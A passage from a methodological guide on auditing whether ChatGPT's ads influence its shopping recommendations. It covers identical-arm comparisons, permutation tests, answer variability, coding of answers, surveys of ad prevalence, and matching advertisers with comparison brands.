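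Other researchers have also found differences between ChatGPT and the API, and the direction of the difference can depend on the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API, and showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and the chat interface did worse than the API. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health questions, found that GPT-5.4 gave longer answers in ChatGPT than through the API. Longer answers can affect a test of ads because they have room for more brands, whether or not those brands advertise.

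### Running the same arm twice

A gap between two arms is hard to judge without knowing how large a gap two identical arms would produce. An *identical-arm comparison* measures this. The tester sets up two arms the same way, sends both the same questions, and treats any difference in the answers as noise.

The method comes from earlier audits of the web. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) describes how a team led by Guha tested whether Google chose different ads for different types of visitor. The team posed as one type twice and another type once. Comparing the two identical visitors showed how much the ads varied even when the type of visitor stayed the same.

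Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues applied the idea to search results in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), work they first published in 2013, when many people worried that search engines showed each user only what that user would like. The team recruited 200 people whose browsers ran a list of Google searches, and ran each search at the same moment from two new accounts. The two new accounts sometimes received different results, and the team used these differences to measure noise. After subtracting the noise, they concluded that personalisation had changed 11.7% of the results that real users saw.

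Hannák and colleagues then created accounts for invented users to find out which factors changed Google's results. To test for an effect of gender, they used a male account, two female accounts and one marked "other". The second female account helped them distinguish random differences in the results from an effect of gender. They also waited 11 minutes between searches, because one Google search could alter the results of another made within ten minutes. Only logging in and the user's location had a measurable effect.

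One duplicate account was enough to test web search in 2012, because two identical Google sessions returned almost exactly the same set of links, though often in a different order. Chatbots vary much more when they recommend products, so a tester needs many accounts in each arm. Recent audits still use duplicates. Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) ran every setting on two accounts with the same name, age and behaviour in their TikTok audit, *From Scroll to Sale*. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) studied online tools that return ads to AI agents. Identical queries brought back nearly the same ads each time, so they could attribute a much larger change to the topic of the query.

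The Stanford study includes a small identical-arm comparison. Three ChatGPT accounts on the same plan answered the same 200 questions about social bias, three times each, and scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. The team found no statistically reliable difference, but its test was less sensitive because it did not take into account that all three accounts had answered the same questions. In the main run, two answers to the same social bias question agreed 94.5% of the time. A rough calculation from that figure suggests that two identical accounts should score within about two points of each other 95% of the time. The 3.2-point gap therefore hints that accounts with the same settings can receive slightly different versions of ChatGPT. The Claude and Gemini accounts showed no such spread, staying within 1.2 points of each other.

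Testers of ads can run an identical-arm comparison with little extra work. The plan for 40 Free accounts already begins with a week in which all of them have ads on, to check that OpenAI shows them ads. During that week, the tester can send shopping questions from every account, divide the accounts at random into two groups of 20, and compare Alderway's mention rate between the groups. Any gap must come from chance or from hidden differences between accounts. If that gap is five points, a five-point gap between ads on and Ads-Free the following week will be weak evidence that ads changed the answers.

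### Shuffling the accounts

A single random split of the accounts gives only one example of a gap that arises by chance, so a *permutation test* considers all the possible splits. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) used this test in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* to study how Google's ad settings affected the ads that simulated users saw.

Suppose a tester has eight Free accounts and randomly chooses four to keep ads on and four to switch to Ads-Free. Over several weeks, the tester asks the same 500 shopping questions from every account and measures how often the chatbot recommends Alderway to each one.

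| | Ads on | Ads-Free |
|---|---|---|
| Mention rate of each account | 70%, 68%, 64%, 62% | 66%, 60%, 58%, 56% |
| Average | 66% | 60% |

To see whether chance could explain the six-point gap, the tester first assumes that the ad setting has no effect. Each account would then have had the same mention rate in either arm, and the draw from the hat would only have decided which arm its rate counted toward. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose four accounts out of eight. The tester calculates the gap for each and counts how many are at least as large as the real one.

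Four of them are. One is the real draw, and the other three would have put these accounts in the ads-on arm:

- 70%, 68%, 66% and 64%, a gap of eight points
- 70%, 68%, 66% and 62%, a gap of seven points
- 70%, 68%, 66% and 60%, a gap of six points

The p-value is 4/70, or 5.7%. This is the probability of a gap at least this large in favour of the ads-on arm if the setting does nothing. Researchers commonly require a p-value below 5%, so the result narrowly misses that threshold. Counting gaps this large in either direction gives 11.4%. A tester should choose between the two versions before seeing the data.

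Eight accounts can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 1 in 70, or 1.4%, even if every ads-on account scores higher than every Ads-Free one. Ten accounts can be split evenly in 252 ways, and 40 in about 138 billion. A computer can estimate the p-value from several thousand random splits instead of checking them all.

The tester should shuffle whole accounts, not single answers, because the draw assigned accounts to the arms. The eight accounts produced 4,000 answers, and a standard test that treated these as independent would put the probability of such a gap below 1 in 10,000. That is far too low, because all 500 answers from one account share whatever model and hidden settings OpenAI gave it. In this example, accounts in the same arm differ by up to ten points, more than random variation in their answers would readily explain.

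Tschantz and colleagues demonstrated the danger by comparing the ads shown to two groups of five simulated users, both treated identically, in each of 20 runs. At a 5% significance threshold, a sound test should produce about one false positive in 20 runs, and each of their permutation tests produced exactly one. A chi-squared test, which treated individual ads as independent evidence, produced 12.

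The permutation test also works when accounts affect each other, because it relies on the random draw and does not require the accounts to be independent. In one of the team's experiments, browsers collecting ads alone received 37 different ads, while those running alongside seven others received 25. ChatGPT accounts might similarly compete for the same advertisers' budgets.

The shuffle has to match how the tester randomly assigned the accounts. Datta and colleagues could run only ten simulated users at once, so they worked in batches and shuffled only within each batch to avoid comparing users who had seen ads at different times. If every account swaps arms after a week, the tester should shuffle which accounts began with ads on. In either case, a high p-value doesn't show that OpenAI is keeping its promise, because a test with few accounts can easily miss a real effect.

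### What OpenAI's terms allow

The Stanford team used software to operate the chatbots' websites, and anyone who tested ads the same way could break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit "automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output", and "Output" includes ChatGPT's answers. They also forbid users to circumvent rate limits, so opening 40 accounts to get around the Ads-Free message limit might break that rule too. OpenAI's *business terms* forbid customers to extract data except as permitted through the API. OpenAI therefore lets testers automate the API, but the API carries no ads and does not reliably match the website.

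Wang and colleagues acknowledge that terms of service may restrict audits like theirs. They sent no more than 150 questions in any three-hour period and paused for two hours whenever they reached a limit. They published their software and advise users to comply with the relevant terms and laws.

After consulting a law clinic, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 automated accounts on X for *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They cite a 2018 US court decision, Sandvig v. Barr, as having allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms in their research. Testers in other countries could not rely on it, and a company might close their accounts whatever the courts decide.

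Blocked accounts can also spoil the results. In the TikTok audit, one device was assigned to follow other users, but TikTok stopped it from doing so, and Sabri and colleagues had to drop that part of the study. If OpenAI blocked more accounts in one arm than in the other, the remaining accounts might no longer be comparable. OpenAI could also leave suspicious accounts running but show them no ads, which is another reason to record every ad.

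Volunteers could collect the answers by hand, which the ban on automatic extraction does not appear to cover. If 40 people each ran one new account and typed in ten questions a day, they would collect 400 answers a day, for perhaps 15 minutes' work each. Hannák and colleagues decided against asking people for screenshots of search results because that method would have covered fewer searches and made them harder to synchronise. Exact timing matters less for shopping advice, since the models and the choice of running shoes rarely change within minutes. Sending each question within a minute or two of an agreed time should be close enough. The organiser should still draw lots to decide who switches to Ads-Free.

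## The Maastricht audit of repeated shopping questions

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much shopping advice from ChatGPT and two Google services changes from one try to the next. The Stanford study couldn't show this because it didn't ask for shopping advice. Most of the 2026 paper's team works at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. The team also includes Anikó Hannák, lead author of the earlier audit of Google's search results.

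The team did not compare ad-enabled answers with ad-free ones. Its audit is useful here because it measured how much answers ordinarily vary and provides a method for turning shopping advice into data.

The questions came from two public collections of real chatbot conversations. The team found 2,528 requests for advice on what to buy and narrowed them to 117 about physical products, leaving out any that gave a price, place, year or product name, or that set more than one condition. The remaining questions were short and open, with a median of eight words, and the team kept their original spelling mistakes. Open questions have many acceptable answers, so they probably produced more variation than narrower ones would have.

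Around the start of September 2026, the team asked each question three times under each of five conditions: on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, through the API of each, and in Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI-written summary called an AI Overview above the results. It used logged-out sessions and Dutch internet connections. Each question to a chatbot website had a new browser profile, and repeats of the same question to ChatGPT were typically about two and a half hours apart. The 1,755 requests produced 1,536 answers. Nearly all the missing answers were AI Overviews, which the team could recover from only 134 of 351 searches.

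Logged-out ChatGPT sessions can carry ads and the API cannot, but comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of ads, because they may run different models. The ChatGPT website did not show which model it was using. When the team asked, ChatGPT named GPT-5.6 Luna, the model the team had chosen for the API, but nobody outside OpenAI could confirm the answer.

### How much the recommendations changed

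The team compared answers using *Jaccard overlap*, the number of items that two lists share divided by the number of different items on either list:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose, using made-up names, that one answer recommends the Alderway Glide and shoes by Brindle, Corran and Dunmoor, and a second recommends the Alderway Glide and shoes by Brindle, Esker and Farlow. The answers name six different products between them and share two, so their overlap is 2/6, or 0.33, even though half of each list appears on the other. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

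The table shows the average overlaps in the audit.

| What the team compared | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, between repeats on the website | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.421 |
| Cited websites, between repeats on the website | 0.260 | 0.298 | 0.459 |
| Cited pages, between repeats on the website | 0.181 | 0.284 | 0.414 |
| Cited websites, between repeats through the API | 0.379 | 0.430 | – |
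| Cited websites, chatbot website against API | 0.120 | 0.148 | – |
| Cited pages, chatbot website against API | 0.048 | 0.119 | – |

An overlap of 0.178 is equivalent to two lists of ten products sharing about three. Someone who asked ChatGPT the same shopping question twice would therefore usually see several new products the second time, even if ads had no effect on the answers.

ChatGPT's answers overlapped with each other about as much as they overlapped with AI Overviews, but the two services don't appear to be interchangeable. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) uses a better comparison, which averages the two services' overlaps with themselves and subtracts the overlap between them. The result would be about zero if the services were interchangeable. For ChatGPT and AI Overviews it is roughly (0.178 + 0.421)/2 − 0.178, or 0.12. AI Overviews are fairly consistent,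 and they match each other much more closely than they match ChatGPT's answers. The calculation is rough because AI Overviews appeared for only some questions.

A tester could compare an ad-enabled arm with an ad-free one in the same way. If answers from different arms overlapped less than answers from the same arm, the arms would differ in some way. But the overlap wouldn't show which brands had gained, so mention rates are a better main measure.

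The Maastricht figures also overstate the variation, because the team did not merge different names for the same product. If the second answer in the shoe example had included "Glide" instead of "Alderway Glide", the lists would have seemed to share one product out of seven, and the overlap would have fallen from 0.33 to 0.14. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore call their product overlaps lower bounds.

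*Ask Again*, by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, did merge the names, and found an average overlap of 0.63 for ChatGPT. In July, the team sent 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity, repeating each one 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States, which produced 60,000 answers. Merging names probably explains much of the difference from 0.178, but the studies also differed in other ways. Only a fifth of the questions in *Ask Again* were about products, and ChatGPT was using an older model. The true overlap for running shoes could lie anywhere between the two figures, so a tester would do better to measure it than to use either one.

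Both studies show that ChatGPT gives more consistent answers to some questions than to others. In *Ask Again*, differences between questions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how stable the answers were, while the topic, the service and the country together accounted for less than 5%. A tester therefore needs a range of questions even within one topic, such as shoes, because some may get more stable answers than others.

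The cited sources also changed between repeats. The Maastricht team counted an average of 2.65 different websites per question after one request to ChatGPT and 5.56 after three. The sources cited by ChatGPT's website and its API overlapped even less than those from repeated requests to either one. The API cited manufacturers more often, while the website tended to cite technology magazines. These differences could lead the two versions to name different brands even if neither had ever carried an ad, which is another reason not to use the API as the ad-free arm.

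### Why the same question gets different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A chatbot writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives every possible next token a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much the choice varies. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%.

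Suppose the candidates are four shoe brands, each a single token, and ChatGPT has just written "For most beginners, I'd start with". Two answers would continue with the same brand only 47% of the time, or 76% at a temperature of 0.5. The choice of brand also affects the rest of the answer, because the model scores each new token based on the text so far. ChatGPT's website has no temperature setting, so a tester can't reduce this variation.

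The same question can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the token with the highest score. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that kept three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010.

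Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which they add numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with almost equal scores. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which an open model answered the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculations, all 1,000 answers were the same.

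ChatGPT may also find different web pages each time. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) compared repeated answers to the same questions and found that when an organisation's own website came up, the odds that GPT would name the organisation were about 15 times as high (an *odds ratio* of 15.3). *Odds* are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a brand's mention rate without its website were 20%, its odds would be 0.25. Multiplying them by 15.3 gives odds of 3.8, or a mention rate of 79%. The true effect of finding the website may be smaller, because ChatGPT might look up a brand's site after the brand has come up for another reason.

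Changing search results are probably not the whole explanation. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared pairs of ChatGPT answers that used the same search query and scored how closely their lists matched, with 1 meaning the same items in the same order. The average was 0.82 when the answers also cited the same websites and 0.77 when they didn't, so matching sources made only a modest difference. But two answers with the same citations may still have drawn on different pages, because citations are an incomplete record of what a search returns. In the Maastricht audit, a search through OpenAI's API returned 37 pages on average, and the answer cited about three of them.

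A company can also send the same question to different models, a practice engineers call *routing*. In *Ask Again*, 19,996 of the 20,000 ChatGPT records were labeled GPT-5.5, so switching between named models explains almost none of the variation in ChatGPT's answers. However, two variants of the model could share that label, and the standing instructions could change without changing the label.

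Time seems to matter less than any of this, at least while the model stays the same. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, asked AI systems to recommend restaurants, cafés and bars in Bali, then repeated some of the questions two weeks later. For OpenAI's model, the overlap between lists was 0.31 when the runs were two weeks apart and 0.29 when both were in the original week. The lists kept changing, but there was no sign that the model's preferences had drifted. This suggests that a brand has a fairly steady mention rate, which testers can estimate by repeating questions.

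Random word choices and rounding differences should tend to average out between ad-enabled and ad-free arms, but differences in routing or search might not.

### Turning answers into data

The simplest way to score a chatbot's answer is to check whether it names a brand. Żatuchin (2026) did this for 50 brands in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, using a list of 77 names and spellings for them. This method counts "Alderway is my top choice" and "avoid Alderway" equally. The Maastricht team excluded products that an answer advised against, so its measure is closer to a count of recommendations.

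The order of the brands can change even when the brands stay the same. In *Ask Again*, two ChatGPT answers to the same question put different items first 28% of the time. It is therefore worth recording the first brand as well as the mention rate, and the first brand is easy to extract accurately. Two people checked 180 lists that an AI model had extracted from the answers in *Ask Again*, and neither found a mistake in the first item.

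An answer can also call a product the best, or recommend it in the first person with a phrase such as "my pick would be". Among answers that recommended a product, ChatGPT used the first person in 79%, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. It called some product the best in 73%, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. This wording is not evidence of advertising, because a chatbot could praise brands that buy no ads just as strongly. A tester needs to record which brand receives the praise, because the 79% would stay the same if ads moved the phrase "my pick" from Brindle to Alderway.

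Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to code the answers and compared its decisions with those that three people had agreed on. They measured the agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the model and the people disagreed on 10% of answers, and chance alone would produce disagreement on 50%, alpha would be 0.8. Researchers often treat 0.8 as good and about 0.67 as the lowest score that supports even tentative conclusions.

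| What the model had to decide | Alpha | Answers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Which products the answer recommends | 0.882 | 46 |
| Whether it states a preference in the first person | 0.776 | 56 |
| Whether it calls a product the best | 0.698 | 56 |
| Whether it asks the user a clarifying question | 0.641 | 56 |
| Whether it recommends any specific product or brand | 0.632 | 90 |
| Whether it gives one main recommendation with alternatives | 0.439 | 56 |
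| Whether it gives an unranked list | 0.079 | 56 |

The model was good at listing the recommended products but poor at classifying how the answer presented them. The team left the two weakest measures out of its results. The other scores are approximate because so few answers were checked.

The score of 0.632 for recommending any product is less worrying for a mention rate than it looks. The model had to decide what counted as a specific product, and "Hyundai car" qualified while "lotion cream" did not. Checking an answer for a named brand such as Alderway requires much less judgement. A tester with a fixed list of brands can search for their names, then use a model or a person only to decide whether the answer recommends each one.

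Whether an answer describes a brand favourably is harder to code. Pitenin had a model label each venue as recommended, mentioned neutrally or advised against. A tester could use the same three labels, or show a model both answers from a pair and ask which describes Alderway more favourably. The second method is probably more sensitive to small differences, but the order of the answers can affect the result. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) asked models to choose between two cars, then asked again with the order reversed. Llama-8B, a small model, chose the first-listed car both times in 26% of trials. Larger models were more consistent, but a tester should still use both orders and count only the verdicts that agree.

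The person or model coding the answers should not know which arm each answer came from. Someone who expects ads to influence ChatGPT may read a lukewarm sentence about Alderway as praise if they know it came from an ad-enabled account.

### How a name-matching error can create an effect

Mistakes in coding don't always cancel out, as Pitenin found in the restaurant audit. The study compared 2,208 answers from four AI systems with a register of 4,776 venues in two areas of Bali, partly to test whether the systems were more likely to recommend a venue listed on Foursquare, a directory of places. An early analysis suggested they were, with an odds ratio of 1.70. After Pitenin fixed the program that matched names in the answers to venues in the register, the odds ratio fell to 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 1.13. That interval includes 1, the value that would mean no association.

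The program was more likely to miss an AI system's recommendation of a venue that was not on Foursquare, so unlisted venues appeared to receive fewer recommendations than they really did.

Such errors can have a large effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI systems recommend 20% of venues, whether or not Foursquare lists them, but the program recognises 95% of the recommended venues that are listed and only 60% of those that aren't. It will report rates of 19% and 12%, which give an odds ratio of (0.19/0.81) / (0.12/0.88), or 1.72, even though the true odds ratio is 1.

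Pitenin's employer, Norly, paid for the study and sells tools that help hospitality businesses appear in AI answers. This is a reason for some caution about the study's business advice. It is a much weaker reason for caution about the matching error, because correcting that error removed a result Norly could have used in its marketing.

In a test of ads, the equivalent danger is a program that recognises a brand more reliably in one arm than in the other. Suppose 60% of answers in both arms recommend Alderway, but the name is more often written as "Alder Way" in the ad-free arm. If the program finds the brand in 95% of those answers in the ad-enabled arm and 85% in the ad-free arm, the measured mention rates will be 57% and 51%, a false gap of six points. This problem is more likely when comparing Free with Plus than when comparing Free accounts with ads on and off, because Free and Plus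 use different models, which may format names differently.

Errors equally common in both arms do less harm. If the program misses Alderway in one of every five answers that name it, in both arms, a true gap of ten points will shrink to eight. The tester will need more answers to detect the gap, but the errors will not create one where none exists.

To find out which kind of error is present, the tester can read perhaps 100 answers from each arm and compare them with the program's results. The sample should include answers in which the program found no brand, because any missed names will be there. If the tester finds a new spelling, the program should search all the answers from both arms again.

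## Two surveys of ChatGPT ads, and how to match advertisers with similar brands

To test whether ads help the brands that buy them, a tester first needs to know which brands advertise. Massive's *How to Monitor ChatGPT Ads at Scale*, a guide from a company that sells tools for this work, notes that ChatGPT ads have no public directory and advises running many varied questions and recording the ads that appear.

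A team of academic researchers and a search-marketing company each surveyed ChatGPT ads on a large scale in the summer of 2026. Neither compared ad-enabled answers with ad-free ones, so neither tested OpenAI's promise. The academic study does give a reason to choose the locations of test accounts carefully. People have already misread one of the company's figures as evidence about the promise.

### More ads for accounts in poorer areas

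Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* on 5 August. They used neighbourhood characteristics to create 91 simulated accounts representing people from different income, racial and ethnic groups. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. That is slightly under three ads per 100 conversations.

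Accounts set in lower-income areas were more likely to see ads, regardless of the race they represented. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98. At that rate, the odds in an area with a median income of $90,000 would be 36% of those in an area with $40,000 (0.98 to the power of 50). If accounts in the poorer area saw ads with 4% of answers, accounts in the richer one would see them with about 1.5%. The real difference could be noticeably larger or smaller, because 0.98 is a rounded figure.

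The team could not say why this happened. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, for example, or the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. The study found no statistically significant effect of race, but it was too small to rule one out.

A tester can guard against the effect of location, without knowing its cause, by connecting every account from the same district. Suppose instead that all the ad-enabled accounts connect from a poor district and all the Ads-Free accounts from a rich one. If ChatGPT recommends cheaper shoes in the poor district, a cheap brand like Alderway will do better in the ad-enabled arm even if ads have no influence. Putting every account in the rich district would remove this false gap but might leave very few ads to test. A district where ads are common is probably better, although the result would then apply mainly to similar places.

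The accounts' histories need to match as well. An account that has spent a month discussing marathons may receive different shoe recommendations, and different ads, from one that has discussed cooking. Even a new account can have some history, through the email address or phone number used to open it. Cox (2026) found in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers and Android advertising IDs to reach particular ChatGPT users. An advertiser needs a list of at least 25,000 entries to target people, but can use a shorter one to exclude them. If volunteers in one arm used their everyday email addresses and volunteers in the other used new ones, the two arms could attract different advertisers.

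Random assignment balances neighbourhood and account history on average, but an unlucky draw can still put most of the accounts from poorer districts in one group. To prevent this, the tester sorts 40 accounts into 20 pairs with the same kind of neighbourhood and the same history, then tosses a coin within each pair to decide which account turns ads off. The permutation test must also swap accounts only within pairs. That still leaves 2²⁰ possible arrangements, or about a million, which is more than enough for the test.

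### How often ads appear

SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software that includes a ChatGPT ad tracker, found ads far more often than the academics did. On 23 July, it gave ChatGPT in the United States 50,006 commercial prompts on 20 subjects. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, reports that 12,974 of the answers (25.94%) came with an ad, always just one and below the answer.

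Much of the difference probably comes from the questions, since some of the academics' prompts, such as how to build muscle, don't ask for a product. Wording also matters among commercial questions. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* covers about two million answers to 3,850 prompts between 22 July and 19 August. Evertune, which helps companies advertise in ChatGPT, found ads with 72% of answers when the prompt contained a shopper's phrase such as "where to buy" or "under $300", and with about 13% when the prompt asked about a quality, such as which car is most comfortable.

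Ads also seem to have become more common during the year, though the evidence is rough. The Star-Telegram reported that the ad firm Floodlight ran 550 queries between 18 May and 4 June and saw ads with 16% of them. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) gave a rate of about 13% for June, with games the lowest category at 6.7%. By September, the rate for video games had reached 47%, according to *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026). These figures come from different prompts and users, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (Seer Interactive, 2026) gives a rate of 77% for prompts the agency tracks for its clients, up from 38% on 9 June. But Seer originally published the June figure as 7.1%, which suggests its early counts missed many ads.

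A tester can't assume that any of these rates will apply to other questions, and should measure how often ads appear with the questions the test will use. If the rate is very low, rewording the questions takes less work than collecting many more answers, because any effect that depends on an ad being present shrinks when few answers come with one. Long conversations don't appear necessary. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads expand as more brands and trigger patterns emerge* describes an early analysis of more than 1,500 prompts in which most ads appeared right after the first question.

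### Why a missing advertiser proves little

SE Ranking also checked whether the answer above each ad mentioned the advertiser. The answer did not cite the advertiser's website in 96.37% of cases, and it cited the exact page that the ad linked to in only 12 cases. It named the brand in 4.44% of cases. Seer Interactive found similar rates. Answers in its survey named the advertiser 5.4% of the time and cited it 3.3% of the time.

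The survey can't show whether OpenAI is keeping its promise, because it doesn't include the rate at which the same brands would have appeared in answers without ads. If ad-free answers to the same questions would have named them 4.44% of the time, ads made no difference, but if the ad-free rate was 2.2%, ads roughly doubled it. Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*, a news report on the survey, therefore had too little evidence to conclude that buying an ad doesn't appear to make a brand significantly more likely to feature in the answer.

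The brand-mention rate would probably be low even without ads, partly because some ads have little to do with the question. SE Ranking judged 14.35% of the ads to be off-topic, meaning they matched their question no better than an ad drawn at random from the data. For example, one answer about dating apps carried an ad for Quince, which sells clothing and jewellery. An answer to that question would be unlikely to recommend Quince, whether or not it was honest. But removing all the off-topic ads would raise the brand-mention rate only to about 5.2%, even if none of their advertisers appeared in the answers.

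Another reason is that many advertisers do not sell what the user asked about. BestMoney, a site that compares financial products, placed at least 13.56% of all the ads. An answer about business loans would normally name lenders, not a site that compares them.

Brands that ChatGPT tends to leave out of its answers may have the most to gain from an ad. Seer Interactive presents ads to its clients partly as a way to appear in conversations where the answer doesn't yet mention them. In the small number of test sessions described in Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026), the answer sometimes recommended a competitor of the advertised brand. If left-out brands buy more of the ads, the overlap between ads and answers would be low even if advertising helped those brands somewhat.

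For the same reason, a high overlap would not prove influence. SE Ranking found that Google's AI Mode cited the advertiser's website in 11.53% of placements, about three times ChatGPT's rate. Google might favour its advertisers, but it might also match ads to questions more closely, or rank the same companies highly in ordinary search.

Another weakness of the citation figure is that a citation is not a recommendation. ChatGPT could recommend Alderway's shoes based on a magazine review and cite only the magazine. It could also cite Alderway's website for the width of a shoe but advise the user to buy a different brand.

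The survey shows that buying an ad doesn't guarantee a brand a place in the answer above it. Ads could still have an influence too small to detect in these figures. To look for one, SE Ranking would have needed to ask the same questions on ad-free accounts and count the same brands.

### Making a list of advertisers

The plan already includes a week in which all 40 Free accounts have ads on, and that week can also supply the list of advertisers. If each account asks ten questions a day, the week will produce 2,800 answers, about 730 of which would carry an ad at SE Ranking's rate. For each ad, the tester should record the brand, the page it links to, the question, the date and where on the screen it appeared. SE Ranking saw ads only below answers, but Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reported in October that OpenAI was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is still processing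 a prompt.

The list should come from the same kinds of question as the test, asked from the same area. Advertisers can target particular places, so a shoe brand might buy ads in Ohio but not in Texas. A few firms can also dominate the ads on a subject. Hungryroot, a meal-kit company, accounted for 79.92% of the food and drink ads in SE Ranking's survey, so a test built on that category would mostly measure how ChatGPT treats Hungryroot.

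Comparison sites, which made up 11.6% of the ads in Seer's data, need to come off the list of advertisers because there is little reason for shopping advice to include them. Shops are also a problem, because a department store's ad might show an Alderway shoe. This may not happen often, since Lurie and colleagues found that ads generally promoted the advertiser rather than an individual product. When it does, it is safest to leave the shoe brand out of both groups, because it gets some of the publicity without having bought the ad.

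No outsider's list will be complete. The academics found 191 advertisers, SE Ranking 1,159, Evertune about 3,200 and Seer 3,697, while OpenAI says it has more than 100,000. A tester who works with one product category has a much easier task, because they need only that category's advertisers. If a shoe brand's ads appeared with one in every thousand answers, the chance of seeing at least one in the 2,800 answers would be about 94%. But the tester could miss a brand that uses email addresses to show its ads only to existing customers, no matter how many questions they asked.

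### Why ChatGPT recommends advertisers more often anyway

Even with a perfect list of advertisers, comparing them with all other brands would be misleading. A firm that can afford ChatGPT ads is likely to be well known already, and more of the model's training text will mention it.

The same marketing budget often pays for both ads and efforts to appear in chatbot answers. Evertune, for example, offers to place a company's ads in ChatGPT and to improve its website so that chatbots mention the company more. A brand could hire Evertune in July, begin advertising in August and appear in more answers in September without OpenAI favouring it.

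The way a tester chooses questions can add to the advantage. Advertisers write their context hints to reach conversations where their product fits. Zhang, Fei and Xiao (2026) simulated this in *CHO-Bench*, using their own ranking software and pools of roughly ten competing ads. Adding hints moved an ad up by 0.56 to 1.16 places on average. If hints work similarly in ChatGPT, the questions that attract Alderway's ads will tend to be ones its shoes suit. A tester who keeps only those questions will see ChatGPT recommend Alderway often, with or without ads.

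### Finding a similar brand that doesn't advertise

A better approach is to match each advertiser with a *comparison brand* that has not appeared in any ad. The two brands should be of similar size, sell the same kind of product at about the same price, and be mentioned about as often in ad-free answers. Researchers can measure how often each brand is mentioned by using a few spare Ads-Free accounts before the main test begins.

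Suppose Alderway advertises and the tester is choosing between three other invented shoe brands.

| Brand | Seen in ads | Typical price | Shops that stock it | Mention rate without ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alderway | Yes | $95 | 900 | 60% |
| Brindle | No | $100 | 850 | 58% |
| Corran | No | $180 | 800 | 61% |
| Dunmoor | No | $90 | 120 | 22% |

Brindle is the best match. Corran's mention rate is slightly closer to Alderway's, but its shoes cost nearly twice as much, so anything that made ChatGPT give more weight to price would affect the two brands differently. Dunmoor is a small brand that ChatGPT seldom mentions.

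Good matches may be hard to find, because the biggest brand in a category has no equal in size and its nearest rival may well advertise too. Dropping such a brand from the test is better than giving it a poor match. The tester can also compare each advertiser with two or three brands and average those brands' mention rates, so that the result depends less on what happens to any one company. Testing ten or more advertisers would be better than testing one for the same reason, and because OpenAI could in principle treat large and small customers differently.

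The tester should write down the matches before looking at any answers from the main test. Otherwise they could easily, even unintentionally, replace Brindle with a brand that made the result more striking.

### Three kinds of question

*Neutral questions* describe a need without asking for a product, such as "How do I start running if I haven't exercised for years?" They test whether ads lead ChatGPT to bring up brands unprompted. Ads do appear with such questions. Zhang and colleagues reproduce an example from Lurie and colleagues' data in which someone asked "How can I build muscle?" ChatGPT's answer discussed protein, and an ad for high-protein meals from HelloFresh, a meal-kit company, appeared with it. Most answers to neutral questions will probably name no brands, so many answers are needed to measure a brand's mention rate well.

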